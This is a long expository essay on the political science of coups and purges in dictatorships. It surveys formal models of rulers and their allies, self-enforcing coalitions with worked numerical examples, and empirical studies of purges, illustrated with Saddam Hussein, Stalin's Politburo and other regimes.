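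In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues forced him out as Soviet leader through a vote of the party's Central Committee, which would seem to put him outside the 303. Allies therefore remove rulers somewhat more often than the number of coups suggests. Excluding natural deaths matters more for Svolik's theory, because a ruler whom nobody can overthrow is likely to die in office. The table therefore leaves out Stalin, the model's best example of an established dictator.

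The theory predicts that some dictators will fall quickly and others will last for decades, with fewer in between than one might expect. Syria has had both. Husni al-Za'im, an army officer, seized power in March 1949, and fellow officers overthrew and shot him that August. His successor lasted until December. Hafez al-Assad took over in 1970, after years of similar instability, and died in office in 2000.

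Svolik also finds that the longer a ruler has been in office, the lower his risk of a coup. This could happen because surviving rulers tend to become established, but the average risk would also fall if no ruler ever gained any power. If half of all new rulers faced a 40 per cent risk of a coup every year and the other half faced 5 per cent, the average in the first year would be 22.5 per cent. By the sixth year most of the vulnerable rulers would be gone, and the average among those who remained would be about 8 per cent, although no individual would be any safer than when he started. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to follow the same rulers and see whether they took control of the army, the police and appointments before their risk fell.

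Long tenures also make established dictators a larger share of those in power at any one time than of all who take power. Suppose the 17 per cent of rulers who become established in the earlier illustration spend five years getting there and 20 more in power, while the rest last three years on average. Established rulers would then account for about half of all the years that dictators spend in office. On a given day, about half the dictators in power would therefore be beyond their allies' reach, even though only about one in six ever gets that far.

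### Saddam Hussein's eleven years

Saddam Hussein's rise to power in Iraq took from 1968 to 1979. He helped President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr get rid of al-Bakr's two partners in the 1968 coup. Meanwhile, he became deputy chairman of the Revolutionary Command Council, the highest authority in the state, and built up the security services. Throughout, he maintained that he was carrying out al-Bakr's wishes and that the leadership was collective.

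The most serious attempt to stop al-Bakr and Saddam from inside the government came in June 1973. Nadhim Kzar, the head of the security police, took the ministers of defence and the interior hostage and planned to have al-Bakr killed at Baghdad airport. When the president's plane was late, Kzar lost his nerve and fled towards Iran with his hostages. By the time troops caught Kzar, the defence minister was dead. The government executed Kzar and his accomplices. It also imprisoned Abdul Khaliq al-Samarrai, a prominent party thinker and potential rival to Saddam, for supposed involvement, and Saddam tightened his control of the security services.

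A failed coup often frees a ruler from his allies' control. The political scientists Timoneda and Chin find that dictators make large and quite rapid gains in personal power after one, at the expense of the ruling coalition. The ruler learns that he is in danger and who his enemies are, and he has an excuse to act against them. Their finding suggests that a ruler may get much of the way to an established dictatorship in a few months. It also means that a failed coup harms colleagues who took no part in it. However, some of these rulers may have provoked the coup by already gathering power, in which case its failure explains less of the later increase.

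Saddam's next gains looked like administrative changes. Al-Bakr made him a general in 1976, though he had never served in the army. In 1977 Adnan Khairallah, Saddam's cousin and brother-in-law, became defence minister. Khairallah was also al-Bakr's son-in-law, so the appointment may have seemed to strengthen the president. That autumn, according to EBSCO's *Saddam Hussein Takes Power in Iraq*, the Revolutionary Command Council declared that every member of the Regional Command, the Baath party's leadership in Iraq, was also a member of the council. This removed much of the remaining distinction between party and state. The larger council had more members who could have objected to Saddam, but he already controlled the security services that watched them.

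On 16 July 1979 al-Bakr resigned, officially because of poor health, and Saddam succeeded him at once. Muhyi Abdul-Hussein Mashhadi, the council's secretary, had reportedly demanded a vote on the change. Six days later Saddam called several hundred party officials to a conference hall in Baghdad and had Mashhadi, by then a prisoner, confess to a Syrian plot. The Conversation's *Saddam Hussein* describes how 50 names were called out and guards led the men away one at a time, while those still seated began to chant their loyalty. Other accounts put the number above 60. A special court sentenced 22 people to death, and Saddam had surviving party members join the firing squads so that they shared responsibility for the killings.

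The dead included five members of the Revolutionary Command Council, among them Adnan al-Hamdani, a deputy prime minister whom many had considered a close friend of Saddam. Al-Samarrai was also executed, though he had been in prison for six years and could hardly have plotted with anyone.

Everyone in the hall now had proof of what Saddam was doing, but they were unarmed and the guards answered to him. Al-Hamdani and the others would have had a much better chance of stopping him in 1970 or 1973, but they had far less reason to try then. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Saddam Hussein* (2007), he consciously modelled himself on Stalin. He was 42 at the time and went on to rule for 24 years, about half of them at war. Officers plotted against him several times in the 1990s and failed each time. An American-led invasion removed him in 2003, making him one of the 16 rulers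 in Svolik's table who fell to foreign intervention.

The case fits the model badly in one respect, since Saddam gained most of his power as a deputy and the ruler, al-Bakr, was among those who lost power to him. Al-Bakr could probably have dismissed Saddam in the early 1970s, but he relied on him for protection from the army. The person to watch in a coalition is whoever is gaining control of its guards and informers, who may not hold the highest title.

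### Allies who wait for one another

Svolik's model treats the coalition as one actor that decides whether to rebel, but real allies decide separately, and each may prefer that someone else take the risk. If a few generals force the ruler to respect the coalition's rights, every member is safer, including those who took no part. If the generals fail, only they are likely to be shot. This free-rider problem can leave a large coalition of powerful people less able to resist than a small one.

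Game theorists study a simple version of this problem called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one ally could stop the ruler alone, at a personal loss equal to 30 per cent of what he would gain from success. If he is the only powerful ally, he will act. With two such allies, each has some reason to wait for the other, and in the symmetric equilibrium there is a 9 per cent chance that neither acts. That chance rises to 16 per cent with three allies and 26 per cent with ten, so in this model the ruler is more likely to succeed when more allies could stop him.

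Coup attempts in autocracies since 1946 fit this argument. Soldiers made fewer attempts to replace the leader where the ruling party was strong, and party officials made fewer where the army was strong. But this pattern could also have arisen because a strong party restrained the leader so well that officers had nothing to resist, or because officers wanted to act but feared that the party would side with him. It is harder to explain by such distrust why the likelihood of a coup led by party officials was about 12 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in the army's mechanisation. Tanks and armoured vehicles are less suited to a quick coup than infantry, so party officials have less reason to count on a highly mechanised army to act for them.

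The free-riding explanation applies when a few people would be enough to remove the ruler. Most coups need more, so an ally may hold back because he doubts that others will join him, and it is dangerous to ask them. If a plotter approaches five colleagues, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. The ruler can improve his odds by rewarding informers and by telling different allies different things, so that no two of them see the same warning signs. A council that meets regularly makes it harder to tell allies different things, which is part of the reason Boix and Svolik think that institutions can stabilise a dictatorship.

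A ruler can also set his allies against each other. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model of divide and rule in which the ruler threatens to take revenue from any group that opposes him and give it to those that support him. Each group is then afraid to move first, and the ruler keeps the revenue himself. If the allies are unequal in strength, the weaker ones may also fear whoever would replace the ruler more than they fear the ruler.

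These objections leave the basic sequence in Svolik's model intact, but they imply that the ruler can escape his allies' control sooner. In the table above, a coup was still worth attempting for the allies as a group when the ruler held 70. If none of them will go first, the regime is already established at 70, or even at 60. An outsider who counts the generals and ministers with troops of their own could thus conclude that the ruler is well constrained even though nothing is stopping him.

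### A member's chances in each regime

In a contested dictatorship, a ruler who wants to remove one member has to consider how the others will respond. He may need to persuade them that the victim is guilty, or at least that nobody else is in danger. This gives members some protection, which was considerable in the Soviet Union after Stalin. Svolik quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who holds that the country was an oligarchy throughout its history except under Stalin. In 1957 Vyacheslav Molotov, Georgy Malenkov and Lazar Kaganovich tried and failed to depose Khrushchev. He sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador, Malenkov to run a power station and Kaganovich to run a potash works, and all three lived past 85. When Khrushchev was later deposed himself, he retired on a pension.

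This protection does not cover a member whom the others agree to remove. In 1953 the same leaders arrested Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former police chief, and had him shot. Allies also risk being caught up in someone else's coup or joining one that fails. In the invented example, the chance of a failed coup in any year rises from about 3 per cent when the ruler holds 60 to about 9 per cent when he holds 70, because the allies attempt coups more often and succeed less often. The years just before a ruler becomes established may therefore be more dangerous for his allies than the years when he was weak.

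Once a ruler is established, coups become rarer, but a coalition member's safety depends on what the ruler wants. Some established rulers, Fidel Castro among them, kill few of their senior colleagues. But members can't predict how a ruler will treat them, and they can't hold him to a promise. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. He returned the following February after Saddam promised him a pardon, and within days gunmen from his own clan killed him, almost certainly with Saddam's approval.

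Obedient allies aren't safe either, since someone else may still overthrow an established ruler. Taha Yassin Ramadan took part in the 1979 purge and served Saddam until the invasion. The government that replaced them hanged him in 2007, less than three months after it hanged Saddam.

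## When does the fear of being next hold a coalition together?

William Riker, an American political scientist, argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that winners keep their coalitions as small as they safely can. If a majority can take a fixed prize and divide it, each member beyond a bare majority reduces the others' shares. He expected larger coalitions mainly where leaders wanted a margin because they were unsure who would stay loyal. He also thought that a coalition that had beaten everyone would soon break up, because nobody was left to take anything from. One of his examples was the alliance against Napoleon. In January 1815, nine months after Napoleon's first abdication, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against their allies Russia and Prussia.

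Riker's reasoning applies again after the first round. In a group of ten near-equals, six can expel the other four. Four of the six can then expel the other two, three of the four can expel the fourth, and two of the three can expel the third. The slightly stronger of the last two can then expel the other. The economist Gordon Tullock predicted in *Autocracy* (1987) that juntas would tend to end this way, with one man in charge.

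But anyone who foresees the whole sequence has a reason to stop it early. A member whom the six invite to join them may realize that he will be one of the two they expel next, and refuse. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) builds a theory on such refusals, in which a coalition holds together when every subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would itself break up afterwards. Refusing to join a purge takes less courage than launching a coup against the ruler who proposes it.

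### Finding the stable coalition

In the theory, each member's power is a number, which might stand for troops, followers or money. A group's power is the sum of its members' numbers, so the three-person coalition {3, 4, 5} has a total power of 12. A group inside a coalition can expel the rest if it holds more than a share α of the coalition's total power. Under a simple majority α is one half, so a group in {3, 4, 5} needs more than 6. Anyone expelled loses everything, including the ability to fight back, and the survivors divide the country's wealth in proportion to their power.

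A coalition is self-enforcing, or stable for short, if no smaller group within it is both strong enough to expel the rest and stable itself. Because the definition refers to itself, it has to be applied to the smallest groups first. A single person is stable, because nobody is left to expel him. This determines which pairs are stable, then which groups of three, and so on. If several stable groups could take over an unstable coalition, the one with the least total power does so, because its members get larger shares in it than they would in the others.

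Any unequal pair is unstable. In {4, 5} the stronger member holds 5 of the 9, so he can expel his partner and rule alone.

In {3, 4, 5} any two members can expel the third, but the weaker of the two should refuse because he would be next. The 4 should therefore turn down an offer from the 5 to expel the 3, and the 3 should turn down an offer from either of the others. Nobody can act alone, since no member holds more than 6, half the total, so the coalition is stable. The 3 is safe even though both his colleagues are stronger, and even if they dislike him. The restraint comes only from the 3 and the 4, since the 5 would gladly join either of them in a purge.

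Adding a fourth member with a power of 10 changes the result. The total power in {3, 4, 5, 10} is 22, so a majority needs more than 11. The new member could form a majority with one or two of the others, but he is stronger than any two of them combined and would then rule alone, so they should all refuse him. The other three have a combined power of 12, which is enough to expel him, and {3, 4, 5} is stable, so they can do this without further expulsions. The weakest member's share of the wealth rises from 14 to 25 per cent.

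In {2, 4, 7, 10} the victim is the weakest member. The total is 23, and these groups are strong enough to expel the rest:

| Group | Power | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 and any one other | 12 to 17 | The 10 expels his partner |
| {2, 4, 7} | 13 | The 7 outweighs the other two and rules alone |
| {2, 4, 10} | 16 | The 10 rules alone |
| {2, 7, 10} | 19 | The 10 rules alone |
| {4, 7, 10} | 21 | Nothing, because no one outweighs the other two |

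The members with power 4 and 7 can hold off the one with power 10 without help from the one with power 2, so losing him doesn't endanger them. In {3, 4, 5}, by contrast, the member with power 4 can't survive without the one with power 3. A member is safe when someone else needs his power to avoid being purged next, so this fear doesn't protect people with no power.

### Small changes that break it

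The balance in {3, 4, 5} fails if the strongest member outweighs the other two together, because he can then rule alone. This happens if his power rises above 7, the weakest member's falls below 1, or the middle member's falls below 2. The middle member therefore has reason to worry when somebody disarms the weakest. A new regiment, a death or an AI system that answers to only one member could endanger people who had no part in the change.

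Caesar, Pompey and Crassus shared power in Rome until Crassus died fighting the Parthians in 53 BC. Within four years, the other two were at war. Acemoglu and colleagues expect juntas of three to be more common than juntas of two because unequal pairs are unstable. This is hard to test because a junta's size can have other causes. Argentina's 1976 junta, for example, may have had three members because it represented the army, navy and air force.

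When members are nearly equal in power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable, with each size one more than double the last. In a group of four, five or six, some three members together hold more than half the power, and three is a stable size, so they can expel the rest. A group of seven is stable because expelling anyone takes at least four people, and no group of four, five or six is stable. The same argument makes 15 the next stable size. If one of seven near-equals dies, three of the remaining six can expel the other three.

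Making expulsion harder can also leave a member less safe. Suppose that expelling anyone from {3, 4, 5} took more than two-thirds of the power instead of more than half. The 4 and the 5 together have 75 per cent, so they could still expel the 3. But the 5 has only 56 per cent of the power in {4, 5}, which would no longer be enough to expel the 4. The 4 would therefore have no reason to fear or oppose a purge of the 3.

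A strong member may be able to save himself by disarming. In {3, 4, 5, 10}, the member with power 10 faces expulsion. If he cut his power to 4.5, the coalition would be {3, 4, 4.5, 5}. Any three of its members would be stable together, and the trio with the least power, {3, 4, 4.5}, would expel the member with power 5. The member who disarmed would end up with 39 per cent of the wealth, but the member with power 5 would now have his own reason to disarm. Cutting power from 10 only to 6 wouldn't help, because {3, 4, 5} would still be the weakest trio. The strong member's colleagues must also be able to see that he has disarmed and believe that he can't easily reverse it. A general who sends a division to the frontier, for example, may be able to call it back.

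Experimental evidence suggests that weaker people unite against someone too strong to trust. In *Too Big to Prevail* (2021), Ke, Morath and colleagues had 240 people in Wuhan play a voting game in groups of four. Three players had 4 votes each and the fourth had either 7 or 9. They first formed a coalition with a majority of the votes. Its members then divided a sum of money, and any division needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. In a pair, a player with 7 votes held 64 per cent and needed his partner's consent, while a player with 9 held 69 per cent and could keep all the money.

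Players with 7 votes got into the winning coalition 93 per cent of the time, but those with 9 got in only 49 per cent of the time. With the extra votes, players' average share of the money fell from 47 to 32 per cent. The extra votes did no such harm when players had to agree on the coalition and the division of the money together, in a deal that nobody could change later, and players with 9 votes then got in about 95 per cent of the time.

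Ke and colleagues found that letting players send messages before forming a coalition did not make those with 9 votes more likely to get in. Those who named a figure said on average that they would accept 49 per cent of the money, then proposed to take 70 per cent. Even without messages, though, more than a third of the coalitions paired a player who had 9 votes with a single weaker one. In 57 per cent of those pairs the strong player offered his partner something, although he could have kept it all, as the theory assumes he would.

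### Members who don't look ahead

If members think only about the next division of the prize, they behave as Riker predicted. In a coalition with members of strength 3, 4 and 5, the weakest possible majority is {3, 4}, which expels 5, and 4 then expels 3. The result is the one-man rule that Tullock predicted, although the strongest member is expelled first. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin returned to this question in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009).

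The later a member would himself be purged, the more patient he has to be to refuse to join a purge now. Suppose {3, 4, 5} share 100 a year, of which the 3 gets 25. If he helps the 4 to expel the 5, he will get 43 a year until the 4 turns on him, and nothing after that. If the 4 would turn on him after one year, he should refuse as long as the trio has more than a 42 per cent chance of surviving from each year to the next. If the 4 would wait five years, and the pair would face the same outside dangers as the trio, he should refuse only if that chance is above 84 per cent.

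Someone who expects the regime to fall soon may join a purge even though he knows he would be next. This expectation is often reasonable, because many coup governments lose their first leader within a year.

Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, tested how far ahead people look. They had 132 students at the University of Hawaii play in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. In each game the computer chose a player to propose a coalition, which passed if the players who accepted held more than half the power. Anyone left out got nothing. If two players remained, the stronger could take the whole prize, usually $5.

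According to the theory, all three players should always stay together. They did so in only about 30 per cent of the early games and 40 per cent of the later ones. In the first few games, more than half the groups ended with one player taking everything.

The 20s should have refused to join any pair, since they would always be the weaker partner. But when a 35 invited a 20 to ally against the 45, the 20 accepted 39 per cent of the time, and in 70 per cent of those cases the 35 then took everything. The 20s also proposed this alliance themselves about a third of the time, and when the proposal passed, they lost everything in 79 per cent of cases.

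Because some 20s accepted, a 35 earned more on average by inviting a 20 ($2.84) than by proposing that all three stay together ($1.80). A player who understood the game perfectly could therefore have good reason to attempt a purge if he expected some of the others not to understand it. The theory depends on members being far-sighted and believing that the others are too.

The students improved with practice. Jandoc and Juarez classified 29 per cent as short-sighted in the early games and 19 per cent in the later ones. About 62 per cent of groups stayed together when the prize in the last game rose to $50, compared with 40 per cent in sessions with smaller prizes, but with only 11 sessions the difference could be due to chance. The members of a real junta have much more at stake, which should make them more careful. But they may not be able to learn from mistakes as the students did over at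 least 12 games for money, because someone who joins the wrong side in a real purge may not get another chance.

### The theory applied to Stalin's Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues apply their theory to the Soviet leadership, using an invented coalition whose members have power {3, 4, 5, 10, 20}, with Stalin at 20. He can't rule alone, because the other four have 22 between them. They could expel him together, but the three weakest would then expel the member with 10, so that member should refuse. No one should help Stalin expel even the weakest member either, because he would then have 20 against 19 and could get rid of everyone else.

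So all five members are safe as long as they all remain. If any of the other four dies, Stalin outweighs the remaining three combined. If Stalin dies, the members with weights 3, 4 and 5 expel the member with weight 10.

The economists match this example to three events. The first is the suicides of Mikhail Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, which they date to 1937–38. They write that the regime then executed 11 current or former Politburo members in less than a year. The second is Andrei Zhdanov's death in 1948, which gave Lavrentiy Beria and Georgy Malenkov an opportunity to destroy his associates. The third is Stalin's death in March 1953, after which the other leaders turned on Beria within four months.

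The first match is much weaker under the usual historical dates. Tomsky shot himself on 22 August 1936, six years after he lost his Politburo seat, so he can hardly have been holding Stalin back. Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, was still a full member when he died in February 1937, almost certainly by suicide. Oleg Khlevniuk's *In Stalin's Shadow* (1995) describes how he had tried to protect his subordinates from arrest, so his death may have removed a real obstacle. But the police had arrested his deputy, Georgy Pyatakov, the previous September, and by then Pyatakov was already dead. The executions of current and former Politburo members in these years began with Zinoviev and Kamenev in August 1936 and continued until February 1940.

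The second match has a similar problem. Zhdanov died on 31 August 1948, but the balance was already shifting by then, because his rival Malenkov had returned to the party secretariat in July. Zhdanov's associate Nikolai Voznesensky lost his Politburo seat in March 1949 and was executed in October 1950. The first two matches are also hard to combine. If Stalin outweighed everyone else by 1937, there was no balance for Zhdanov's death to upset in 1948 unless the other leaders had somehow restored one. A ruler that strong should also have expelled all his colleagues, yet Molotov, Kaganovich, Voroshilov and Mikoyan kept their seats through the Terror.

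The third match is the best, since Beria controlled the police and his colleagues plainly feared him. But the economists chose the numbers with these events in mind, and nobody could have measured a Politburo member's power precisely enough to rule out small errors that would change the result. With the other four numbers fixed, the five-man coalition holds only if Stalin's power is between 19 and 22. At 18.5, he and three others could safely expel the member whose power is 3, and above 22 he could rule alone.

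In the Soviet power struggles of the 1920s, Stalin twice turned on the partners who had helped him defeat rivals. Zinoviev and Kamenev joined him to keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin, and Trotsky lost his post as head of the army in January 1925. By December of that year Stalin was defeating Zinoviev and Kamenev with the support of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, who all lost their own Politburo seats in 1929 and 1930.

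Stalin's former allies did eventually realise that they could be next. Zinoviev and Kamenev allied with Trotsky in 1926. In July 1928 Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev and compared Stalin to Genghis Khan, but by then Kamenev had no power to help him.

### Real power is harder to count

One reason for such late alliances is that people misjudge their own strength. The theory assumes that everyone knows everyone's power. In {3, 4, 5}, the member with power 4 refuses to help expel the member with power 3 because he knows that the member with power 5 is stronger than he is. If he wrongly believed himself the stronger, both would agree to the purge. Political power is especially easy to misjudge because it depends partly on whether soldiers and officials will obey an order that nobody has yet given.

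People's combined power is also not always the sum of their individual power. The members with power 3 and 4 restrain the member with power 5 only because they have 7 between them. If distrust between them wasted a third of that, they would have less than 5, and the strongest member could rule alone.

The theory also assumes that the stronger side is certain to win and that the fight destroys almost nothing. That may be fair for a night-time arrest by the only armed men in the building, but it describes a civil war poorly. Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power, and that a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, as in the earlier example of the two commanders. If the 4 and the 5 attacked the 3, they would win 75 per cent of the time and share 80 instead of 100. The 4 could expect 27, less than the 33 he already has, and the 5 could expect 33 instead of 42. Both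 would therefore leave the 3 alone, even if neither feared being next.

Many dictatorships may rest on this kind of deadlock. In their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) discuss the argument that it is misleading to describe nondemocratic politics as "winner takes all". Power is often balanced between factions that cannot defeat one another. Members of such a regime can survive without being especially far-sighted, as long as a fight remains too risky for everyone.

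A strong member may also purge another without asking anyone to join him. In 36 BC Octavian, who shared power in Rome with Mark Antony and Lepidus, won over Lepidus's soldiers, stripped him of his share of the government and kept him in confinement. Antony had good reason to oppose this, since he would be next, but he was campaigning far away in the east. Octavian defeated him at Actium five years later.

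The theory treats people who are expelled as if they were dead, but some come back. Deng Xiaoping lost his posts in 1966 and again in 1976, returned to high office both times, and was China's most powerful leader by the end of 1978. Egorov and Sonin note that the possibility of violent comebacks matters a great deal where leaders hold power for life, and that purging challengers raises the stakes if the regime later falls.

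The chance of a return makes expulsion less final for the victim, but it can also make expulsion more likely. Suppose the 4 and the 5 send the 3 into exile with his following intact. If the 5 later threatens the 4, the 4 can invite the 3 back, and together they will outweigh the 5. This gives the 4 less reason to fear the first purge, so he may agree to it, but it also gives the 5 a reason to kill the 3 instead of exiling him.

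To know whether he was safe, a member would need to look at every group that could expel him, find someone in it who would be next, and judge whether that person understood the danger and expected the regime to last long enough for it to matter. In {3, 4, 5}, the only group that could expel a member is the other two. In a coalition of seven near-equals, 22 groups could expel any given member, and in a coalition of 15 there are 6,476. He would also have to repeat the exercise after every death or promotion, so in practice a member of a large coalition could study only a few of his colleagues. In {3, 4, 5}, the 3 can rely only on the 4, so he should make sure that the 4 knows how strong the 5 has become.

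## Which members are purged, and when?

The clearest pattern in past purges is that rulers purged founding members at a higher rate than members who joined later. Goldring and Matthews followed 572 members of ruling bodies, 145 of whom already had their seats on the day the regime began. Rulers purged 32 per cent of these founding members and 10.5 per cent of the other 427.

### Founding members and later recruits

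Goldring and Matthews give several reasons why founders look dangerous to a ruler. He could not govern without them at first, so they could bargain for strong positions. He can choose later recruits from many candidates and set the terms himself. Founders also filled their ministries with their own followers, while their successors inherit people with other loyalties. And because founders plotted or fought together, they know which colleagues would be useful in another plot.

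These strengths should also make founders harder to remove, but the ruler usually knows more than they do and can choose when to act. Founders faced a higher risk of being purged than later members in all ten of Goldring and Matthews's statistical models, which controlled for different combinations of age, length of service, military background, country and type of regime. The size of the difference is much less certain, with estimates ranging from about two and a half times a later member's risk to almost fourteen times.

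The two groups also met different fates:

| Worst fate within three years | Founding members | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Not purged | 99 | 382 |
| Purged without further punishment | 12 | 16 |
| Exile | 9 | 1 |
| Prison or house arrest | 23 | 8 |
| Execution | 2 | 20 |

A founder was more than eight times as likely as a later member to go to prison, but less than a third as likely to face execution within three years. Goldring and Matthews argue that prison suits a ruler who fears a founder's supporters because it cuts the founder off from them without making him a martyr, whereas an execution may frighten other senior people into moving against the ruler first. By one estimate, President Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew Teodoro Obiang, the deputy defence minister, feared he would be next, and in 1979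 he overthrew Macías and had him shot.

However, the three-year limit may account for much of the difference in executions. Zinoviev, Kamenev, Bukharin and Rykov all belonged to the Politburo in December 1922, when the Soviet data begin, and Stalin had them all shot, each more than seven years after losing his seat. Counting those four and Trotsky would raise the number of founders killed by the state from two to seven, or 4.8 per cent. Some later members also died after the limit, including Nikolai Uglanov and Sergei Syrtsov, but adding those two would raise the later group's rate to only 5.2 per cent. In the Soviet case at least, founders were killed longer after losing their seats than later members were, so their lower execution rate within three years does not show that they were safer.

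Goldring and Matthews found that older members were less likely to be purged. A military or security background made no clear difference, though soldiers have the most obvious means of staging a coup. They also found little evidence that rulers purge founders mainly in a regime's early years, so founders who survive the first five years may still be at risk.

### A minister's chances over ten years

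Ministers lose their posts far more often than members of the inner circle are purged. In *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, Baturo and Olar (2026) examined the cabinets of 402 autocrats in 109 countries between 1967 and 2020. They counted a minister as dismissed if he left the cabinet and never returned, so the count includes some who retired or died. The average dismissal rate was 22 per cent a year. It was 18 per cent under rulers who lasted more than ten years and 32 per cent under the rest.

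If every minister had the same 22 per cent risk of losing his seat each year, his chance of keeping it for ten years would be 0.78¹⁰, or about 8 per cent. At the lower rate of 18 per cent, it would be 0.82¹⁰, or about 14 per cent.

Goldring and Matthews's data allow a similar rough calculation for worse outcomes. The 572 members in the data served an average of 7.3 years, or about 4,180 years in total. Dividing the 91 purges and 22 executions separately by that total gives the annual risks below.

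| Outcome | Annual risk | Chance of avoiding it for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving an autocrat's cabinet | 22% | 0.78¹⁰ = 8% |
| Purge from a top ruling body | 2.2% | 0.978¹⁰ = 80% |
| Execution after such a purge | 0.5% | 0.995¹⁰ = 95% |

Founders and later members served for about the same length of time, so the same method gives founders a 64 per cent chance of avoiding a purge for ten years, compared with 86 per cent for later members.

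These calculations all assume that everyone in a group faces the same risk every year. If half the ministers faced an annual risk of 4 per cent and the other half 40 per cent, the average would still be 22 per cent, but about a third of the cabinet, rather than 8 per cent, would last ten years.

A minister's risk of being purged may also change with time. In *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014) model a ruler who watches how capable each minister is of staging a coup and whether the minister would gain by attempting one. A new minister has few contacts and poses little danger. As the minister builds a following, the ruler has more reason to dismiss him. Eventually the minister's post may become valuable enough that he would no longer risk losing it. To use invented numbers, if ruling the country is worth 100 to a minister and his coup has a 30 per cent chance of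 success, attempting it is worth 30 on average, so a post worth 40 would keep him loyal but one worth 20 would not.

The careers of ministers in post-colonial sub-Saharan Africa fit this account. Francois and colleagues found that the risk of dismissal rose at first, then dropped once a minister was entrenched. The drop alone would be weak evidence, because it could occur simply because the ministers most at risk leave first, as with rulers and coups. But those early departures can't explain the initial rise. Goldring and Matthews found no link between length of service and purges, but they tested for a steady increase or decrease and could have missed a risk that rose and then fell.

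An official can lose a post and stay in the ruling group. Between 1994 and 2020, Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the security police. One retired, and the other seven moved to jobs such as defence minister, ambassador or head of a state company. Baturo and Olar argue that such reshuffles serve a ruler better than dismissals, because a reshuffle breaks up an official's following while giving him a reason to stay loyal.

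In their data, a ruler who dismissed nobody had about a 6.5 per cent chance of losing office in the following year, and one who replaced his whole cabinet had about a 23.5 per cent chance. With reshuffles, the chance fell from 12 per cent for a ruler who moved nobody to 4 per cent for one who moved the whole cabinet. Few rulers go to either extreme. An increase in dismissals from 18 per cent of the cabinet, the figure for long-lasting rulers, to 32 per cent, the figure for short-lived ones, would raise the odds of losing office by about a quarter.

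Coup attempts were also more common where rulers dismissed more ministers. It is hard to say which caused which, since a ruler who senses a plot may dismiss people in response. Baturo and Olar allowed for factors including protests, failed coups and economic conditions, but they acknowledge that they can't prove from their data that dismissals shorten a ruler's time in office.

### Purging while the allies are weak

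Sometimes the order of events leaves less doubt that an attempted purge provoked a coup. In October 1999 the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was out of the country. Musharraf's officers took control within 17 hours. In July 2023 President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger decided to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, who overthrew him two days later.

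A ruler therefore has most reason to purge his officers when they are strong, but that is also when they are best able to resist. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers wait until a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed. In Svolik's model secrecy helps the ruler, but in Sudduth's the allies can see the purge. It also takes time to weaken them, because dismissed officers at first keep some influence over their former troops.

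The allies compare the chance that a coup would succeed today with the chance they will have later if they let the purge go ahead. Suppose the army is in disarray and a coup today would have a 20 per cent chance of success, but without a purge the army would recover and the chance would rise to 50 per cent. The ruler can make the allies' temporary weakness permanent with a purge that holds the later chance down to 20 per cent, and they will gain nothing by rebelling now. If the chance were instead 50 per cent today and 20 per cent later, the allies would want to act at once, and even a small purge would make waiting less attractive.

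Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders of 111 autocracies between 1969 and 2003. She recorded a purge when a leader removed or demoted military or security officers, or the ministers in charge of them, because he saw them as rivals or opponents. Purges occurred in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years, or about one in ten.

Her first test covers the period after a successful coup. A coup shows that enough armed people support the new ruler to overthrow a government, so anyone who wants to remove him will expect to find few partners. As time passes, the coup becomes a weaker guide to whom people support now. Sudduth's estimates imply that the odds of being overthrown in a coup were initially about a third as high for rulers who had taken power in one as for other new rulers. This advantage was gone by about the sixth year.

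At the start of their rule, the odds that rulers who came in by coup would purge officers were about three times those of other rulers, but by the sixth year they were only 1.4 times as high. When Sudduth left out purges of people connected to the previous government, the initial ratio was still about 2.4, so these rulers were also purging people who had helped them take power.

In her second test, Sudduth compared each ruler's estimated risk of a coup with the usual level in his country. The odds of a purge were about 8 to 11 per cent higher for each percentage point the risk was below that level. She estimated the risk from factors such as national income, military spending and the ruler's time in office, so her estimates may differ from what the ruler himself believed.

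These results seem to conflict with Goldring and Matthews's finding that founders face no special danger early on. But in Sudduth's data, rulers who had not taken power by coup were least likely to purge at the start, so a study that averages the two kinds of ruler could miss both patterns. Sudduth also looked only at people with access to armed force, while Goldring and Matthews included many civilians.

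A ruler may misjudge how weak his allies are. Gaafar Nimeiry seized power in Sudan in 1969 and later dismissed three officers who had helped him. One of them, Hashem al-Atta, led a coup in July 1971, and its leaders held Nimeiry prisoner for three days. The coup failed after other officers refused to join, and Nimeiry had its leaders executed.

### After a failed coup

About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, according to Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin. Many of those who suffer afterwards hold civilian posts. Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2022) found in *The Morning After* that autocrats remove more cabinet ministers after a failed coup. High-ranking ministers and those in strategic posts were most at risk, while loyal, long-serving ministers were safer. A minister can therefore be in danger because of what he controls, even if he took no part in the plot.

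Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reproduced the original results. However, the FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of such checks, lists one reproduction of the study and records the outcome as mixed. In Sudduth's data, a ruler who had already survived a coup attempt had about 2.1 times the odds of purging officers in a given year. That would raise a 10 per cent risk to about 19 per cent.

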